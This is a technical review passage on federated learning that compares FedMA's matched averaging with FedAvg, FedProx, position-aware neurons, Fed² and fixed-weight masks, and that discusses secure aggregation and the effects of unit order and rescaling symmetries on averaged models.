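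Wang and colleagues tested the repeated version on two tasks. In the first, 16 clients trained VGG-9 on CIFAR-10, with class shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$. In the second, an LSTM learned to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays. Each speaking role was a client, and the experiment used 66 roles with at least 10,000 examples each. All clients took part in every round.

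The comparison included FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$ to each client's loss to keep the client's weights $w$ close to the global weights $w_t$ it started from. FedMA made 11 passes, which required 99 rounds for VGG-9 and 33 for the LSTM, and FedAvg and FedProx had the same number of rounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Best number of local epochs | Shakespeare | Best number of local epochs |
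|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMA | 87.53% | 150 | 49.07% | 5 |
| FedAvg | 86.29% | 20 | 46.63% | 2 |
| FedProx | 85.32% | 20 | 45.83% | 5 |
| Ensemble | 75.29% | – | 46.06% | – |

FedMA scored 1.2 points higher than FedAvg on the images and 2.4 points higher on the text. Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each method, with no spread over repeated runs, and they chose the number of local epochs by accuracy on the test set.

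FedMA's advantage was larger when measured by the amount of data sent. A FedMA client uploads each layer once per pass, whereas a FedAvg client uploads the whole network in every round. VGG-9 has about 3.5 million weights, or 14 MB at four bytes each. A client therefore uploads roughly 150 MB over 11 passes of FedMA, compared with roughly 1.4 GB over 99 rounds of FedAvg.

The global model grew only slightly, to 1.11 times the original number of weights for VGG-9 and 1.06 times for the LSTM, whereas an ensemble needs 16 and 66 times as many. Every hidden layer in VGG-9 gained exactly 15 units, one fewer than the number of clients. The first layer grew from 32 channels to 47, and the last from 512 units to 527. The penalty on new units seems to have determined this growth, since growth that reflected features only some clients had would probably vary between layers.

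Wang and colleagues also varied the number of local epochs on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 150, with six passes of FedMA and 54 rounds of the other methods. FedMA improved with longer local training, while FedAvg got worse and FedProx only partly avoided the decline. They concluded that only FedMA allows clients to train for as long as they want. This could help where communication is limited and computation is plentiful. The experiment does not show whether drift or misalignment causes FedAvg's decline.

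"Federated Learning with Matched Averaging" also split CIFAR-10 into 25 non-IID parts of about 2,000 images each and added clients five at a time. A single pass of FedMA became more accurate as clients joined, but nine rounds of FedAvg became less accurate, even though the total amount of data grew.

### How fair the comparison was

In all of these experiments, FedAvg and FedProx ran without the shared initialization that McMahan and colleagues made part of FedAvg. Wang and colleagues report this in an appendix and argue that separate starting weights are more realistic for networks that clients have already trained.

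This probably lowered FedAvg's accuracy only slightly over 99 rounds, because the first broadcast gives all clients the same weights anyway. In their 2022 paper on position-aware neurons, Li and colleagues ran FedAvg from a common starting model, with the same number of clients, class skew and local epochs as the original experiment. It reached 86.83% accuracy, half a point above the original figure and 0.7 points below FedMA.

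Separate starting weights matter more when there are only nine rounds. Averaging unrelated weight vectors leaves 45% of their length with five clients and 20% with 25, and this shrinkage occurs in each of the nine layers. With more clients, FedAvg therefore resumed training from smaller weights. This may explain part of its decline in the experiment that increased the number of clients, a decline Wang and colleagues attribute to differences in the data.

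Xiao and Cheng later compared FedMA with FedAvg, giving FedAvg a shared start. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on non-IID parts of CIFAR-10 for five rounds, one for each layer. With 10 clients, FedMA reached 46.3% accuracy and FedAvg 46.8%. With 15 clients, the figures were 42.8% and 42.4%, and with 20 they were 42.6% and 34.2%. So the shared start removed FedMA's advantage with 10 and 15 clients, but not with 20.

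Local training time is another difference. FedMA needed 150 local epochs for its best result, 7.5 times as many as FedAvg. Li and colleagues list results at equal settings, some from earlier papers and some from their own runs of the published FedMA code. All are for VGG-9 on CIFAR-10:

| Clients | Taking part per round | $\alpha$ | Local epochs | FedAvg | FedMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | all | 0.5 | 20 | 86.29%, rerun 86.83% | 84.0% |
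| 16 | all | 0.1 | 20 | not listed | 83.91% |
| 16 | 40% | 0.5 | 20 | not listed | 48.25% |
| 20 | 40% | 1.0 | 40 | 78.34%, rerun 79.76% | 65.0% |

At 20 local epochs, FedMA was two to three points worse than FedAvg. Its lead in the original experiment therefore depended on giving its clients much more local training. In the second row, though, FedMA lost almost nothing when the class shares became far more uneven. Weighting the output layer by class may have helped.

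The largest loss came when only some clients took part in each round. With 40% of 16 clients participating, FedMA fell to 48.25%. Fed², a method that separates features into groups in advance, reached 81.23% under the same conditions, so partial participation alone does not explain the drop. Li and colleagues give no explanation. One possible cause is that a FedMA client rebuilds its network from the server's last matching, and a client that was absent has no recent matching to use.

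### Grey and coloured images

Wang and colleagues also proposed FedMA as a remedy for biased data. They turned 95% of the training images grey in five randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes, and 5% in the other five. A network trained on all these images can use colour as a shortcut to guess the class. In the test set, half of the images in every class were grey, so colour did not help identify the class.

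Pooled training reached only 75.9% on this test, compared with 88.5% for training and testing on ordinary images. With SGD instead of AMSGrad, the figures were 78.7% and 91.2%. Repeating the rarer kind of image in each class until both kinds were equally common helped only slightly. Training on data with equal numbers of grey and coloured images in each class gave 87.8%, but in practice this would require collecting new images.

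For the federated test, one client received the five mostly grey classes and the other the five mostly coloured ones. FedMA did noticeably better than pooled training, FedAvg and FedProx. Pooled training is therefore not always an upper bound, at least when the test data are distributed differently from the training data.

Much of the benefit probably comes from how the data were divided. All five classes on each client are equally grey, so a client's model can't use colour to tell them apart. FedAvg's clients had this advantage too, but FedMA preserves it in the output layer by weighting the clients by class. Each class exists on only one client, so all of its output weights come from that client. The clients also trained for 50 local epochs with FedMA and only five with FedAvg and FedProx, although Wang and colleagues report that longer training made FedAvg converge poorly.

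The motivating example was a classifier that associates white dresses with brides because most of its photographs come from America and Europe. The proposed remedy was to treat each region as a client. But regions would normally share most of their classes, unlike the two clients in the experiment. The server would also have to know in advance which division of the data removes the shortcut.

### Demands on clients and server

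FedMA needs one round per layer to build a complete model. The U-Net that Xiao and Cheng tested has 19 layers, so a single pass takes 19 rounds. Clients also have to store their half-finished networks between rounds and return for the next layer. If the server picked 40% of the clients at random for each layer of VGG-9, a given client would be present for all nine layers only about once in 3,800 passes. For large federations of phones, *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends methods that require little computation on the client and no stored state.

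The server's work grows quickly with the number of clients. For $J$ clients with $L$ units in a layer, the Hungarian algorithm takes time ranging from order $L^3$, if all units match, to order $(JL)^3$, if none do. With 16 clients, the worst case takes about 4,000 times as long as the best. Wang and colleagues used an implementation that was orders of magnitude faster than a basic one, but its running time grows at the same rate.

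Li and colleagues report that a single FedMA round took about four hours on a machine with four ten-core processors and one graphics card, compared with several minutes for their own method. The machine also simulated the clients, so the four hours may include local training. Eleven complete passes would take almost two days if a round here means a complete pass, or more than two weeks if it means one layer.

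The original method also excludes two common building blocks, batch normalization and residual connections, which Wang and colleagues left for future work. They removed all batch normalization from VGG-9. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, could therefore compare FedMA with their own method only on VGG-9. Their method avoids matching by training the server's model on unlabelled data to reproduce the clients' averaged outputs.

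Residual connections conflict with FedMA's layer-by-layer matching. A block's output has to keep the order and width that the server has already fixed for the block's input, but FedMA's matching step would reorder and widen the output.

Xiao and Cheng found a way to include batch normalization. After training, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean $m$ from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a learned factor $g$ and adds a learned constant $h$. These operations can become part of the preceding convolution. If the channel has filter weights $K$ and bias $b$, the equivalent channel without normalization has

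$$K' = \frac{g}{s}K, \qquad b' = \frac{g}{s}(b - m) + h$$

The server can match these new weights as usual. Xiao and Cheng applied FedMA to U-Net this way. FedAvg's accuracy never stabilized on this network, and the reported figure is the best of 19 rounds.

### Secure aggregation

To match hidden units, the server has to see each client's weights, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that even a server that follows the protocol faithfully can inspect individual updates and may infer private data from them. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates.

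Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, do this with random masks that cancel. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number $R$. For example, suppose $R = 100$ and clients A, B and C have the values 12, 30 and 25. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 75, and B and C on 10.

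| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 40 + 75 = 127 | 27 |
| B | 30 − 40 + 10 = 0 | 0 |
| C | 25 − 75 − 10 = −60 | 40 |

The server adds 27, 0 and 40 and gets 67, the sum of the three original values. Each number on its own looks random. For a neural network, clients first round their weights to whole numbers and then mask each one. The full protocol also lets the remaining clients remove the masks of those who drop out, and tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients.

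In the system that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes, several resource requirements of secure aggregation grow with the square of the number of participants, which limits a group to a few hundred. The server runs the protocol separately for each group and then adds up the group totals.

FedAvg is compatible with secure aggregation because a weighted mean needs only two sums, $\sum_k n_k w^k$ and $\sum_k n_k$. FedMA's output layer would be compatible for the same reason. Matching is incompatible because the server has to measure distances between different clients' units, and distances between masked vectors are meaningless. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* states that methods that cannot work with sums alone are incompatible with secure aggregation, and in 2021 it listed approximating model fusion with sums as an open question.

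Some newer methods avoid the conflict by keeping each model on its client. *CovFedAvg* (Lucchetti and Völp, 2026) does this and searches for a common model through aggregated messages. On gas sensor data, it reached a balanced accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 88.9% for FedAvg. But ordinary distributed fine-tuning with a matched budget reached 91.7%, so the improvement over FedAvg may come from the additional computation. The FedMA experiments did not include a matched-budget control.

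### Hospital records

Matched averaging remains in use for small groups of institutions. *FedEHR-Gen* (Bai, Song and Li, 2026) uses it to generate artificial patient records from several hospitals' data. Each hospital trains an encoder, which compresses thousands of yes-or-no entries into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the entries. The server combines the encoders. The hospitals then jointly train a second network that generates sequences of compressed records, and each hospital decodes these with its own decoder.

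The matching compares units layer by layer, as FedMA does, but is simpler. The server pairs each hospital's units one to one with those of the combined encoder from the previous round, and the layers keep their width. It combines all layers of the encoder in the same round, without retraining between them.

Bai and colleagues used five hospitals from the eICU collection of intensive-care records to compare how often each entry occurred in the real and the artificial records. For data prepared to predict acute respiratory failure, the agreement ($R^2$) was 0.67 with FedAvg, 0.72 with FedEHR-Gen and 0.77 with pooled training. For data prepared to predict death, it was 0.65, 0.70 and 0.71. The reported spreads were 0.03 to 0.04, so the gains over FedAvg are not much larger than the variation between results.

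They also trained models to predict these outcomes from equal amounts of real and artificial data. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare outcomes and is 1 for perfect predictions. This area rose from about 0.15 with FedAvg to 0.17 for respiratory failure, and from 0.34 to 0.41 for death.

FedEHR-Gen changes FedAvg in two ways. It matches the encoders, and it gives hospitals with unusual data less weight when combining the second network. Bai and colleagues removed each change in turn. Predictions for both outcomes became noticeably worse without the matching, and worse by a smaller amount without the weighting. The matching test removes only the matching, unlike the original comparison of FedMA with FedAvg, so it is better evidence that matching itself can help.

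The reason for the improvement is less certain. Bai and colleagues argue that plain averaging gives the entries of the compressed records different meanings at different hospitals. But the server sends every hospital the same encoder with or without matching, so the entries have the same definition everywhere, and matching can help only by improving that shared encoder. They also found little difference between using the plain average of all encoders as the first reference and using one hospital's encoder. This would be surprising if the units were in completely different orders, because the plain average would then blend unrelated units and be a poor guide for matching.

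Using a fixed reference could make matching compatible with secure aggregation. Every hospital already has the combined encoder from the previous round, so it could find its own permutation, reorder its weights and send them in masked form. The server would then need only the sum of the weights. The first reference is a plain average, which the server can also compute from a sum. FedMA cannot move its matching to the clients so easily, because it builds the global units from the other clients' weights during the same round.

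## Keeping units aligned during local training

The server does not need to match hidden units if the unit at each position has the same role on every client. Several methods aim for this by changing the network, or the way clients train it, so that two units can no longer swap places without any effect. The server still takes ordinary averages, so these methods, unlike FedMA, work with secure aggregation. But clients have to adopt them before training starts, so they can't be used to merge existing models.

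### A fixed number at each position

Suppose that in the two-unit network that computes $f(x) = x$, the first position adds 0.5 to the input of whichever unit is there, before the ReLU, and the second position adds nothing. These offsets are tied to the positions, so they don't move when the units swap.

| Input | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ReLU(3.5) − ReLU(−3) = 3.5 | ReLU(3) − ReLU(−2.5) = 3 |
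| −3 | ReLU(−2.5) − ReLU(3) = −3 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(3.5) = −3.5 |

The two orders now give different outputs, so a swap during training would change the client's loss. Training could still reach the other order, because if the swapped network also learns biases of −0.5 and 0.5, these compensate for the fixed numbers and the network computes exactly the same function as the original.

### Position-aware neurons

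Li and colleagues built this idea into every hidden layer in 2022 and called the result position-aware neurons. Let $z_j$ be the weighted input of unit $j$, including its bias, in a layer with $J$ units numbered from 0. The additive version computes

$$h_j = \sigma(z_j + e_j), \qquad e_j = A\sin(2\pi Tj/J)$$

and the multiplicative version computes

$$h_j = \sigma(z_j\,e_j), \qquad e_j = 1 + A\sin(2\pi Tj/J)$$

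The amplitude $A$ sets how much the positions differ, and $T$ is the number of sine periods across the layer. All clients use the same values $e_j$ and do not train them. In a convolutional network, each channel gets one value. When $A = 0$, the network is ordinary.

For eight units, $T = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, the multiplicative values are 1, 1.07, 1.1, 1.07, 1, 0.93, 0.9 and 0.93. A sine takes most of its values twice, so the units at positions 1 and 3, for example, can still swap without changing the output. A layer with 256 channels has 127 such pairs. A sequence that rises steadily from one end of the layer to the other would avoid these repeated values.

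The shuffle test measures how much a network depends on the order of its units. Li and colleagues pass some data through the network, reorder the hidden units with their weights and biases, leave the position values where they are, and pass the same data through again. The shuffle error is the length of the difference between the two output vectors, divided by the number of outputs. It is zero for an ordinary network. In VGG13, a 13-layer convolutional network, the error grew in proportion to $A$ for the additive version and much faster for the multiplicative version, whose values multiply one another from layer to layer. The choice of $T$ hardly mattered. Shuffling also lowered the test accuracy of trained networks, and the drop was bigger with a larger $A$.

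The experimenter does the reordering in this test, so the test cannot tell whether units would have changed places during training.

A large $A$ also makes a network harder to train. Li and colleagues kept $A$ below 0.25 for the additive version and 0.75 for the multiplicative one, because training could fail above those values. Even within these limits, position values slightly lowered accuracy when the network trained on pooled data, and switching to the Adam optimizer did not help much. In federated learning, the multiplicative version with $A$ around 0.1 worked best.

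There the position values did improve accuracy, by about one to two points on average across different numbers of clients and local epochs. The gain was larger when the clients' data differed more. In the 16-client CIFAR-10 setting from the FedMA experiments, with 20 local epochs, accuracy rose from 86.83% with FedAvg to 88.49%. With 20 clients, 40% of them taking part in each round, it rose from 79.76% to 81.94%. Position values also improved FedProx, SCAFFOLD and two other algorithms. But for these comparisons Li and colleagues tried three versions and reported the best one, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a user could expect. In about 13% of their settings, ordinary units did best.

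### Ordinary training in disguise

In the additive version, the position value $e_j$ can be combined with the bias as $\tilde b_j = b_j + e_j$, which gives an ordinary network with biases $\tilde b_j$. Because $e_j$ is constant, each gradient step changes $\tilde b_j$ exactly as it changes $b_j$, and the average of the clients' combined biases is the average of their biases plus $e_j$. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, additive position-aware neurons are therefore equivalent to FedAvg with different starting biases. The shuffle test detects a difference only because it moves one part of the combined bias without the other.

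The multiplicative version is also an ordinary network, with incoming weights $\tilde w_j = e_jw_j$. Here the steps do change:

$$\tilde w_j \leftarrow \tilde w_j - \eta\,e_j^2\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tilde w_j}$$

Each position has its own learning rate, $\eta e_j^2$, which lies between 0.81 and 1.21 times the usual rate when $A = 0.1$. To take on the role of any other position, a unit only needs its incoming weights and bias to grow by at most 22% or shrink by at most 18%. This does little to prevent swapping, and the random starting weights already distinguish the positions far more strongly.

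Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, found that even holding the biases fixed throughout training does not remove the symmetry effectively. Position-aware neurons are a weaker constraint, since their ordinary biases remain trainable. When Li and colleagues tested two networks that started from different weights, they still used optimal transport to match the units, and position values improved the average of the matched networks only slightly.

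### Groups of channels for groups of classes

In *Fed²*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021) extend the fixed order of the output layer backwards into the hidden layers. They leave the early layers as they are, since these learn basic features that all classes can share. They divide each later layer into groups of channels and remove all connections between groups. Each group then connects only to the outputs of its own classes.

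On CIFAR-10, with ten groups, each group handles one class. The gradient from the "cat" score reaches only the cat group and the shared layers, so the cat group learns to recognize cats on every client. The server averages each group with the other clients' groups for the same classes. If all clients use the same layout, this is ordinary position-by-position averaging.

The grouping prevents channels from moving between groups, but they can still change order within a group. A layer of 250 channels has about $3 \times 10^{492}$ possible orders. Dividing it into ten groups of 25 leaves $(25!)^{10}$, or about $8 \times 10^{251}$. If one channel in the cat group detects ears and another detects whiskers, the architecture does not determine which comes first.

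With 16 clients on CIFAR-10, Fed² reached 88.29% after about 40 rounds, two points above FedAvg's published figure. Yu and colleagues also varied the number of classes that each of ten clients held:

| Classes per client | VGG-9, FedAvg | VGG-9, Fed² | MobileNet, FedAvg | MobileNet, Fed² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 83% | 67% | 86% |
| 4 | 84% | 88% | 71% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 79% | 90% |
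| 10 (IID) | 88% | 90% | 85% | 91% |

Fed² outperformed FedAvg even with IID data, by two points for VGG-9 and six for MobileNet. FedAvg ran on the original networks, so the gain may come from the grouped architecture suiting the task better. Training both architectures on pooled data would test this.

Fed² also uses group normalization, which computes means and variances within groups of channels for each input and so does not depend on a client's mix of data. On VGG-9 with four classes per client, FedAvg without normalization reached 84.13%. The grouped network reached 85.46% with batch normalization and 88.26% with group normalization. Most of the gain therefore depended on the choice of normalization, although adding group normalization to the original network lowered its accuracy slightly, to 83.34%. MobileNet normally uses batch normalization, whose stored statistics can differ a lot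 between non-IID clients, so some of its 19-point gain may also come from the change in normalization.

Separating the classes also limits the disturbance caused by classes missing from a client's data, an effect unrelated to the order of units. For example, a client with no cats in its training data keeps pushing the cat score down. In an ordinary network, this also disturbs channels that other classes use, but in Fed² it disturbs only the cat group and the shared layers.

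The drawback of Fed² is that classes cannot share features in the later layers, and each group has only a small part of the layer's capacity. On CIFAR-100, 10 or 20 groups improved on FedAvg by 2.7 points, but 100 groups, one per class, improved on it by only 1.9. When Li and colleagues reran Fed² with 16 clients and $\alpha = 0.1$, it reached 82.26%, compared with 85.82% for position-aware neurons.

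### Fixed weights as anchors

Li, Li and colleagues, who in 2024 tested pairs of networks with the same start and different batches, proposed holding some of the weights constant. Before training, they draw a random mask $m$ with a 0 for each weight to be fixed and a 1 for each weight to be trained. All networks use the same starting weights and the same mask, and each training step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

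where $g$ is the gradient and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask fixes individual weights, typically 40% of them, so most units keep some fixed and some trainable connections. Suppose that unit 1 has a fixed weight of 0.3 from some pixel and unit 2 has a fixed weight of −0.2 from the same pixel. The two units can no longer exchange their weights exactly.

For networks with five hidden layers of 200 units, trained on MNIST, fixing 40% of the weights raised the accuracy of the equal average from 59.4% to 84.8%. Matching the units afterwards raised it further to 97.1%, so many units must still have been misaligned despite the fixed weights.

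Holding more weights fixed improved the averaged network but made the individual networks worse. Pruning, which sets the masked weights to zero, harmed individual networks more, and those with 80% or more of their weights pruned hardly learned at all.

Federated learning can soften this trade-off because each round can use a new mask. In the variant FedPFN, the server draws a mask for each round and all clients use it. In FedPNU, clients train with the mask for the first half of their local epochs and with its opposite for the rest, so every weight gets some training in every round. With 20 clients and five local epochs, the results were:

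| Data and network | $\alpha$ | FedAvg | FedPFN | FedPNU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 100 | 65.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.1 | 57.5% | 62.2% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 100 | 73.4% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.1 | 50.9% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 0.1 | 28.5% | 34.5% | 35.3% |

The gains were small for nearly IID data and mostly larger for skewed data. In a separate test with three local epochs and $\alpha = 0.3$, keeping the same mask in every round removed the benefit. The small convolutional network reached 64.9% with the fixed mask, compared with 64.8% for FedAvg and 65.7% for FedPFN, and ResNet20 fell slightly below FedAvg. These differences are no larger than the spread between runs, about one point. A fixed mask also leaves 40% of the weights untrained, which could hide a benefit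 from better alignment.

### What each method requires

| | Position-aware neurons | Fed² | Fixed weights (FedPFN, FedPNU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the network | One constant per hidden unit | Grouped later layers and output layer | None |
| Settings to tune | Amplitude, additive or multiplicative | Number of groups, number of shared layers | Share of fixed weights |
| Extra server work | None | Pairing groups by class | Drawing and sending a mask each round |
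| Cost in model quality | Slight loss in pooled training | No sharing of late features between classes | Less training for each weight |

Fed² is the hardest to fit to an existing system. Yu and colleagues chose its number of shared layers by examining a network that had already trained for 50 epochs, and the server has to know the classes in advance. Li and colleagues found that position values gave no improvement when combined with group normalization.

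### Alignment or restricted movement

A method that keeps client weights close to their common starting point improves the averaged model by making hidden units less likely to change places and by limiting client drift. A gain in accuracy could come from either effect.

Li and colleagues found that position values considerably reduced the distance between client weights and their average. They attribute the larger gains on skewed data to a regularizing effect, in which the shared values steer all clients' gradients in a similar direction. The size of the reduction is puzzling, because with $A = 0.1$ the learning rate averaged over all positions is only 0.5% higher than usual. Smaller steps cannot explain the reduction, since the average rate rises slightly.

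There is a stronger case that fixing weights helps by restricting movement. Li, Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, which limits how far the output of the averaged network can differ from the average of the two networks' outputs. The limit is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of incoming weights that are fixed, so fixing 40% of them lowers the limit to 77% of its value with none fixed. But the theorem treats the trainable weights of the two networks as independent random numbers. The limit falls because the networks differ in fewer weights, not because their units are in a more similar order.

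The results for FedPNU support the same conclusion. No weight keeps its common value for the whole round, so FedPNU has no lasting anchors, yet it did about as well as FedPFN. In both variants, each weight receives less training between averages. Li, Li and colleagues themselves suggest that fixing weights may act as regularization, since it sometimes made the individual networks more accurate too. With a pretrained ResNet-18, for example, individual accuracy rose from 65.3% to 69.1%.

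FedProx also breaks the permutation symmetry for the duration of a round, because it penalizes moving away from the global weights. If two units start the round with incoming weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and exchange them, the penalty rises in proportion to $\|v_1-v_2\|^2$. This makes FedProx less suitable as a control, even though it limits movement without changing the network.

A better control would train ordinary clients with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, so that their weights move as far from the start as they do under the method being tested. If accuracy were equal, restricted movement would be enough to explain the gain. Less movement also means fewer swaps between hidden units, so the experiment would have to measure unit order directly, by matching the client models just before averaging. If misalignment causes the loss of accuracy, matching should improve the average of fully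 trained ordinary clients about as much as the method does, and it should reorder few units in clients that used the method.

Another useful measure is how much the channels that the clients use for each class overlap, by position, with those the averaged model uses. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, this overlap was about 0.85 with IID data and 0.55 with non-IID data at $\alpha = 0.05$. A method that keeps units in place should raise the overlap for non-IID data.

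Nobody seems to have published such a control for federated learning. The closest experiments average pairs of networks that trained separately. Lim and colleagues fix some of each unit's incoming weights at random values that differ between positions but are the same in both networks. These values are large, unlike the anchors of Li, Li and colleagues. In one example, their standard deviation was 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. For residual networks of eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier fell from 2.64 to 0.03 without matching, while matching ordinary networks with *Git Re-Basin* left a barrier of 0.51.

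Fixing some of the weights lowered the barrier without bringing the networks much closer together. In a test with graph neural networks, which process data about linked items, the barrier was 0.07 with fixed weights and 1.45 without them, while the average distance per weight was 0.000159 and 0.000174, respectively. Fixing weights also slowed training. Ordinary residual networks took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those with the most and largest fixed weights took up to 72.

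*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same kind of mask, one with the fixed weights set to zero and the other with them set to large random values. In both versions, different positions have different patterns of trainable weights, so exact swaps are impossible. With zeros, the average of two MNIST networks was still poor, and matching improved it about as much as it did for ordinary networks. With large values, averaging worked without matching, and leaving every unit in place was nearly the best possible matching. Large values helped residual networks only to some degree. Both versions had the same number of trainable weights, so limiting that number is not enough to keep units in place.

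The explanation is that a unit can often make up for a missing connection. If its weight from one pixel is fixed at zero, neighbouring pixels may supply nearly the same information. Large fixed weights are harder to work around, because a unit that takes over another position's job has to cancel its own fixed weights and imitate the other unit's. Bürgin and colleagues measure this cost by the smallest sum of squared trained weights that will do. When the fixed weights dominate, a swap of units $i$ and $j$ raises it by about

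$$\frac{2}{\mu}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of weights that are trainable, and $v_i$ is the part of unit $i$'s fixed weight vector that affects its output on the data. If the data vary in only a few directions, many of these vectors lie close together and swaps become easy again. In networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights, averaging lowered training accuracy by 46.4 points when the data varied in two directions and by 6.1 points when they varied in 32. Fixed biases fail for the same reason, since they differ along a single direction.

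Large fixed weights also largely determine which inputs activate each ReLU unit, whatever the trained weights are. The layer's output then depends almost linearly on the trained weights, and averaging does little harm to a linear function. Bürgin and colleagues proved for normally distributed inputs that the remaining error shrinks with $\beta^{3/2}$, where $\beta$ limits the size of the trained part relative to the fixed part. Limiting $\beta$ is another way to restrict movement, since two networks can be far apart in absolute terms but have moved little relative to the fixed weights they share. Bürgin and colleagues also proved that such networks cannot approximate certain functions well, so the same limit that makes averaging more stable also restricts what they can learn.

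The federated methods break the symmetry much more weakly. Position values vary by about 10%, and the anchors in FedPFN keep the size the weights had at the start of the round. Such small differences would probably not keep units aligned across separately trained networks. Clients that start from the same weights may need less to keep their units aligned, but they also have less misalignment to prevent.

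## Rescaling, rotation and network width

Even when two networks have their hidden units in the same order, the units can have different scales, which also harms the averaged model. But averaging can work for very wide networks, whatever the order of their units. Both facts limit how far differences in unit order can explain why averaging fails.

### Units of different scale

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, because both sides equal $cz$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Its contribution to class $c'$ is then

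$$\frac{U_{lc'}}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c\big(\sum_d x_dV_{dl} + b_l\big)\Big) = U_{lc'}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d x_dV_{dl} + b_l\Big)$$

which is what it was before. Every unit can have its own factor, and the same holds for the channels of a convolutional network.

Suppose two clients have learned the same unit at the same position, but one client stores it rescaled by $c$. The average has $(1+c)/2$ times the original incoming weights and $(1+1/c)/2$ times the original outgoing weights, so the unit's contribution grows by the factor

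$$\frac{1+c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+1/c}{2} = 1 + \frac{(c-1)^2}{4c}$$

Averaging can change the function even when both clients store their hidden units in the same order. For example, two clients can each hold a two-unit network that computes $f(x) = x$. The first has hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). The second stores the first unit at $c = 10$ times the scale, with hidden weights (10, −1) and output weights (0.1, −1). The average has hidden weights (5.5, −1) and output weights (0.55, −1), so it computes about $3.03x$ for positive inputs and $x$ for negative ones. The factor for positive inputs is 1.13 when $c = 2$ and 1.56 when $c = 4$.

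Mismatched scale does less damage than mismatched order. The averaged unit in this example still responds to the right inputs, though too strongly, whereas averaging misordered units blends unrelated patterns.

A shared start also makes large differences in scale unlikely. As Deng and colleagues recall from earlier work, gradient descent in very small steps conserves the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Let these lengths be $u$ and $v$ on one client, and suppose that another client ends with the same unit rescaled by $c$. Both clients started with the same difference, so

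$$c^2u^2 - \frac{v^2}{c^2} = u^2 - v^2$$

The left side increases with $c$, so $c = 1$ is the only solution. Real training takes larger steps and often uses momentum or an adaptive optimizer, so the rule holds only approximately.

### Reordering and rescaling compared

Deng and colleagues also tested how much each symmetry contributes to failed averages. They divided 10,000 MNIST images at random among 50, 100 or 200 clients. Each client independently trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For CIFAR-10, they used 2, 5 or 10 clients, each training a small convolutional network on 1,000 images, with equal numbers from every class. They averaged the client models once, after local training.

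The algorithm aligns each client model in turn to the mean of the others, without needing labels. It orders the units in each layer by solving an assignment problem and picks a scale between 1/32 and 32 for each channel to bring the weights as close as possible to that mean.

| Data | Clients | Average client | Rescaling only | Reordering only | Both | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
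| MNIST | 50 | 79.2% | 11.1% | 85.0% | 85.3% | 96.2% |
| MNIST | 100 | 72.7% | 11.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% | 96.2% |
| MNIST | 200 | 62.9% | 11.5% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 44.0% | 19.3% | 43.7% | 45.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 44.5% | 10.2% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 44.6% | 10.0% | 40.4% | 41.5% | 71.0% |

Without alignment, most averaged models did no better than guessing. For two CIFAR-10 clients compared at the same epoch, the averaged model's accuracy was 17.3% without alignment, 18.4% with rescaling, 43.6% with reordering and 45.6% with both. The loss barrier was 0.52 without alignment, 0.50 with rescaling, and zero with reordering, with or without rescaling.

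Differences in the order of hidden units therefore cause most of the damage from these two symmetries. Rescaling alone barely helps, because adjusting a unit's scale does not help when it is averaged with a unit that has a different function. Once the units are in matching order, rescaling adds 0.2 to 0.3 points on MNIST and 1.2 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. After the full 50 epochs, it added 2.8 to 3.8 points on CIFAR-10.

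The optimizer may explain part of the contrast between the datasets. The MNIST clients used SGD without weight decay, which roughly follows the conservation rule, while the CIFAR-10 clients used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that does not. The networks also differed in type and width, so this is only a guess.

After both corrections, the aligned average of ten CIFAR-10 clients was still 29 points below pooled training and three points below the average client. No other smooth symmetry holds for all networks of these types, so the remaining gap must come mainly from other causes, such as real differences between the clients' features, the loss of variance in the average, or imperfect matching. Pooled training is also a demanding standard for a single average of clients with so few images, and an ensemble would have been a useful comparison.

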